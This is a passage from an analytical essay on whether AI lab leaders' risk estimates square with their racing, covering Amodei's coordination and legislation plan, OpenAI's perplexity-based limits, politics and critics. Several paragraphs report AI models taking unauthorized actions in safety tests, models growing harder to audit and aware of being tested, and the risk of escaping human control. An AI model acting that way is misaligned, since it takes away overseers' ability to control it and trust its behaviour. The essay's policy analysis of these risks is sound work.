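Amodei seems less anxious than the officials Qian describes. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei's November essay as saying that the United States has a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. But Qian quotes Amodei's September warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

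This explains why he asks for coordination instead of a long pause at Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped alone for a year, it would probably fall behind OpenAI or Google within months, and they would go on to build the models it was worried about. If the American labs slowed down together, none would lose its place to the others, and they could continue until China caught up. Any longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

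## Replies that would make the two positions consistent

Even a leader who accepts that his lab can't stop alone for long can defend a moderate estimate in several ways, some much better than others. He can say that the estimate already allows for the race, or that safety research will keep up without much delay. He can argue that a careful lab does good by taking part and setting an example. Or he can look to agreements and laws that would slow everybody at once.

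### The estimate may already include the race

One possible reply is that a leader's catastrophe estimate needs no correction if he never expected much restraint in AI development. A single overall estimate should already account for rivals who won't stop. On this view, critics are wrong to assume that his estimate relied on restraint.

There is some evidence that Amodei did allow for rivals. He told CNN that he used to give unconditional probabilities, which cover every way events could go, including an all-out race. Two months before he gave his 25 percent figure, he also told Big Technology Podcast that neither other companies nor America's adversaries would stop if one company did. Pichai can't use this defense as easily, because he said his optimism came from expecting humanity to respond. Musk's remark that AI would most likely be good doesn't indicate what he expected his rivals to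 do.

This defense, though, would require Amodei to explain why a race in which nobody holds back would usually turn out fine. Suppose that when he said 25 percent, he gave restraint only a 10 percent chance and put the risk with restraint at 2 percent. The risk without restraint must then have been about 28 percent, since 0.1 × 2 plus 0.9 × 28 comes to roughly 25. He would have expected a race without restraint to end well almost three times in four. That view is consistent, and it just about fits his remark that the wrong path could be riskier than his old figures. But the possibility of withholding a dangerous model couldn't be much of the reason he expected such a race to end well.

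A 2025 forecast that accounted for the race would also need updating. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mostly because AI was increasingly able to help build its next generation. Unless something else had reduced the risk by as much, his estimate should have gone up.

### Safety research may keep up on its own

A leader could instead say that restraint was never necessary, because researchers will learn to control models about as fast as the models gain power. Amodei hoped for something like this in 2025, and the hope was plausible. A year later, OpenAI's Astra behaved far better than its predecessor in the company's own tests, but the next version of Astra fell short.

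Amodei no longer thinks safety research alone is enough. He wrote in September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that labs must also slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His change of mind carries more weight than a critic's doubts would, because he runs a company that set out to show that labs could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He expects AI to help considerably with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to improve models as quickly as AI-driven research might allow. He bases this on what happened in mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when a somewhat better model suddenly began producing one groundbreaking result after another. Pachocki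 thinks pretraining research could see a similar burst of results as soon as 2027. He also expects the next improvements to make models harder to audit and more aware that someone is testing them.

AI models already take actions that nobody asked for. In late July, according to Freedom Bunker, the UK AI Security Institute found such behavior in 10 of the 122 tests it ran. Models took 19 unauthorized actions in all, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

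Safety research could still succeed. But a leader who relies on it alone now disagrees with both the head of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, who know as much as anyone about how that research is going.

### The case for taking part

Anthropic's oldest defense is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so the world is better off if careful people help build it. Amodei wrote in September that refusing to build it would mean either giving up the benefits or putting AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Martin finds "a collective fatalism" across the industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will.

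A person can think AI is dangerous and still lead a company that builds it, if AI will be developed anyway and the other candidates to lead that work are worse. This answers a common criticism, which David Sacks made when he said, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei shouldn't be leading Anthropic if he sincerely thinks AI might wipe people out.

A lab leader could be the best person available to run the lab whether the chance of catastrophe is low or high. This defense, like Anthropic's "calculated bet", is therefore consistent with any estimate of catastrophe. Amodei claims only that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", which would be true even if the risk fell only from 85 to 80 percent. The defense also depends on rivals carrying on.

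In January 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much about it, while "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless".

### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei also thinks a careful lab changes how its rivals behave. He calls this a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other labs can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the same staff. Anthropic's published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

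Scaling policies offer some support. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports a June 2025 op-ed in which Amodei said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's on disclosing safety information. The British government was also encouraging such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Labs also adopted written policies more readily than firm commitments to restraint. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both left themselves room to do less if rivals did less, and Anthropic later dropped most of its own promise to pause.

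Amodei anticipated part of this problem in the same op-ed. He argued that Congress might have to require labs to keep disclosing safety information, because their incentive to do so voluntarily could change as models became more powerful. His worry is sensible, but it implies that market forces may weaken just as the danger grows.

Embedded evaluators are a newer test. Under Amodei's proposal, an outside team such as METR would have ongoing access to a lab, much like an employee's. It would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the lab's training process and its finished models. Government supervisors already work among the staff at banks in a similar arrangement. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within a day, and the news agency ANI reported that he also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Amodei notes that the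 White House has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

That is remarkably fast for a competitive industry, though a pledge requires little of a lab until the evaluators arrive. Rivals can also set an example for Anthropic. When OpenAI published data on its pretraining progress in November, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If Anthropic responds by publishing its own figures, that would be good evidence for Amodei's theory.

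A lab can lead by example only by staying near the front, which makes everyone go faster. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In his response to the November essay, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A lab could then get some of the benefit from second place while speeding up the field less.

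Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the lost time matters. Suppose that Anthropic's example lowers the industry's risk by 5 percentage points, but the added competition brings dangerous AI forward by six months. If a year of extra safety work would cut the risk by 8 points, losing six months adds 4 points, and the risk still falls by 1 point overall. If a year would cut it by 12 points, the risk rises by 1 point instead. These figures are invented, but Amodei himself says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The more he thinks extra time would help, the more Anthropic's example has to achieve to make up for any time lost because of its presence.

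### Amodei's plan for coordination and law

A leader has a better defense if he grants that no lab can hold back alone for long but expects companies and governments to hold back together. He can then truthfully say that his lab can't stop while its rivals continue, and still expect a good deal of restraint. Amodei now relies mostly on this defense.

His September plan has three steps. First, frontier labs accept embedded evaluators, which would make it possible to verify any later promise to slow down. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps needn't happen strictly in that order. In the meantime, he wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports.

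In November he proposed five principles for American legislation. Lifland quotes much of the detail. The table's last column gives the closest thing Anthropic has done voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Assessments before more powerful training runs, with approval from its responsible scaling officer |
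| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, and government power to block training, internal use or release | No general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for independent reviewers at every frontier lab | Evaluators already at work inside the company |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | A 14-day wait |
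| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | A delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run |

Amodei was already asking for some of this in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for mandatory outside testing, under which an agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks. At that time he wanted AI models treated like aircraft, which have to pass inspection before they fly. By November he also wanted the government to be able to stop a lab from training a model or using it internally, the stages where many of the year's dangers had appeared.

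The waiting period is the most unusual idea. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build another. The rule matters more as AI gets better at research. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 255 days, or about 42 percent longer. If AI research sped up until each new model took only 15 days, the same wait could stretch the cycle to 90 days, six times as long. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

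Even at 90 days per model, a lab could produce four generations a year, each one building the next. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". His objection may be too harsh, since the agency could extend the wait substantially and the pacing principle could stop a dangerous model altogether, but both would depend on officials acting in time.

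They would also have to recognize which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might later do, so judging models one by one will fail. They think companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Lifland, their colleague, would rather cap the computing power labs can use for AI research. Computing use would be easier to measure, though the cap would also slow harmless work. He expects many disputed decisions but still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

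### The limits OpenAI proposes

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

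Lab leaders also describe their position in a way that fits an assurance game, in which each lab would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants shared standards so that the more cautious labs don't lose out.

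To agree on a limit, labs need a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI reports them as logarithms. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. Assuming natural logarithms, that means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent. The model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76, or roughly 47 percent. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 percent. He proposes that labs agree not to cross some limit until they reach a definite milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

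Pachocki lists four problems with the measure himself:

- Labs train and test their models on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify them.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. A score can't tell a regulator which dangerous ability will appear, or when.
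- Step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. A lab could therefore respect the limit and still build something much more dangerous.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the minimum is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38 percent of the remaining gap. If it is 0.4, the same improvement closes only 17 percent.

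The third problem looks the most serious for a safety limit, because labs would have a strong incentive to work on whatever the measure missed. The idea still has some merit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity would be a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

OpenAI's proposal for AI safety limits is only an idea for now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and InfoCom adds that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot.

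### Competition law and governments

Labs can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a pact to improve models more slowly could look like that sort of cartel. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the labs to police themselves without anyone's permission "or a cartel".

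A law that binds every lab avoids this problem, because companies that obey it aren't making a deal with their competitors. Without one, a lab can act alone, publicize what it has done and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators and OpenAI did with its perplexity scores. Acting alone gives rivals some reassurance but doesn't oblige them to respond.

President Trump opposes a slowdown. In September he dismissed Amodei's call for pacing by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But he has supported voluntary measures. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's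 *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Associated Press reported that on September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of several leading labs support the bill, including a safety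 researcher at OpenAI, but that it is unlikely to pass.

The bill's definition may also be a problem because it might cover a product that OpenAI is already selling. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and OpenAI itself says that its latest model represents AGI.

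Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes, which improves the prospects for regulation. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His term lasts until January 2029, and Amodei forecasts powerful AI in 2027 or 2028. A leader whose estimate relies on federal law is therefore counting on Trump changing his mind, Congress overriding him, or AI staying manageable for longer than the leader expects. An accident worse than the one in July could quickly change the politics, but the labs would have to survive it first.

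States may act sooner. Anthropic has backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency, and Amodei wants any federal law to leave states largely free to be stricter. But transparency laws alone don't control how fast labs develop AI.

No American law would bind Chinese labs. Anthropic said in June that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios reported that after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Amodei's proposals may also look contradictory to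 Beijing, because he wants China's cooperation on safety but, according to Mowshowitz, also backs three bills meant to restrain China.

The defense based on coordination and law is logically the strongest, but much of what it depends on hasn't happened yet. It makes Amodei's positions consistent only if he thinks governments are reasonably likely to act in time, and he hasn't said how likely he thinks that is.

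### The charge of commercial motive

Some critics consider all of these defenses irrelevant because they don't believe the leaders want to slow down. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a global pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't consider the call genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The Tech Trenches blog points out that Anthropic's June pledge applied only if every rival slowed down too, and calls it a promise the company would never have to keep.

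Others suspect that the leaders want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video startup, argues that rules only the largest labs can afford to follow would let those labs write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. That complaint is a good one. His argument about competitors is weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, which would have exempted most startups. It covered only developers that trained very large models and either had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

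Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes much of Amodei's November essay but concludes that Anthropic wants to race toward recursive self-improvement "with as little oversight from democratically accountable bodies as possible". He says the company has lobbied for only one federal bill, a draft that the industry wrote in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. Amodei says that passing as much of his new plan as he can will be one of his top priorities. Bullock says someone could easily test whether he means it by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

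Le Pogam thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, and Bullock thinks it wants too little. Both could be right if Anthropic wanted rules that burdened others more than itself. But a 60- to 90-day wait would apply to Anthropic too, and if a company were ahead in using AI for research, the wait would hold it back at least as much as it held back its rivals.

If the critics are right about the motives, the catastrophe estimates are less informative, but they could be either too high or too low. A company might exaggerate the danger to make its product seem powerful, or play it down to avoid frightening investors or inviting a ban. Coxon accused executives of roughly the latter. The timing also makes it hard to explain the estimates simply as a way to sell shares. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he put the risk at "maybe 10% or 20%" in July 2023, more than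 three years before the company went public. According to Martin, Altman has said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering, though he could have had other reasons to wait.

A selfish motive also wouldn't show that AI is safe. If Amodei privately thought the risk was 2 percent, his positions would no longer conflict, but his opinion doesn't determine how dangerous AI is. Anyone who had trusted the labs' promises to hold back would have to consider restraint less likely. Their own estimate of catastrophe should then go up, unless they also had some independent reason to think AI was easier to control.
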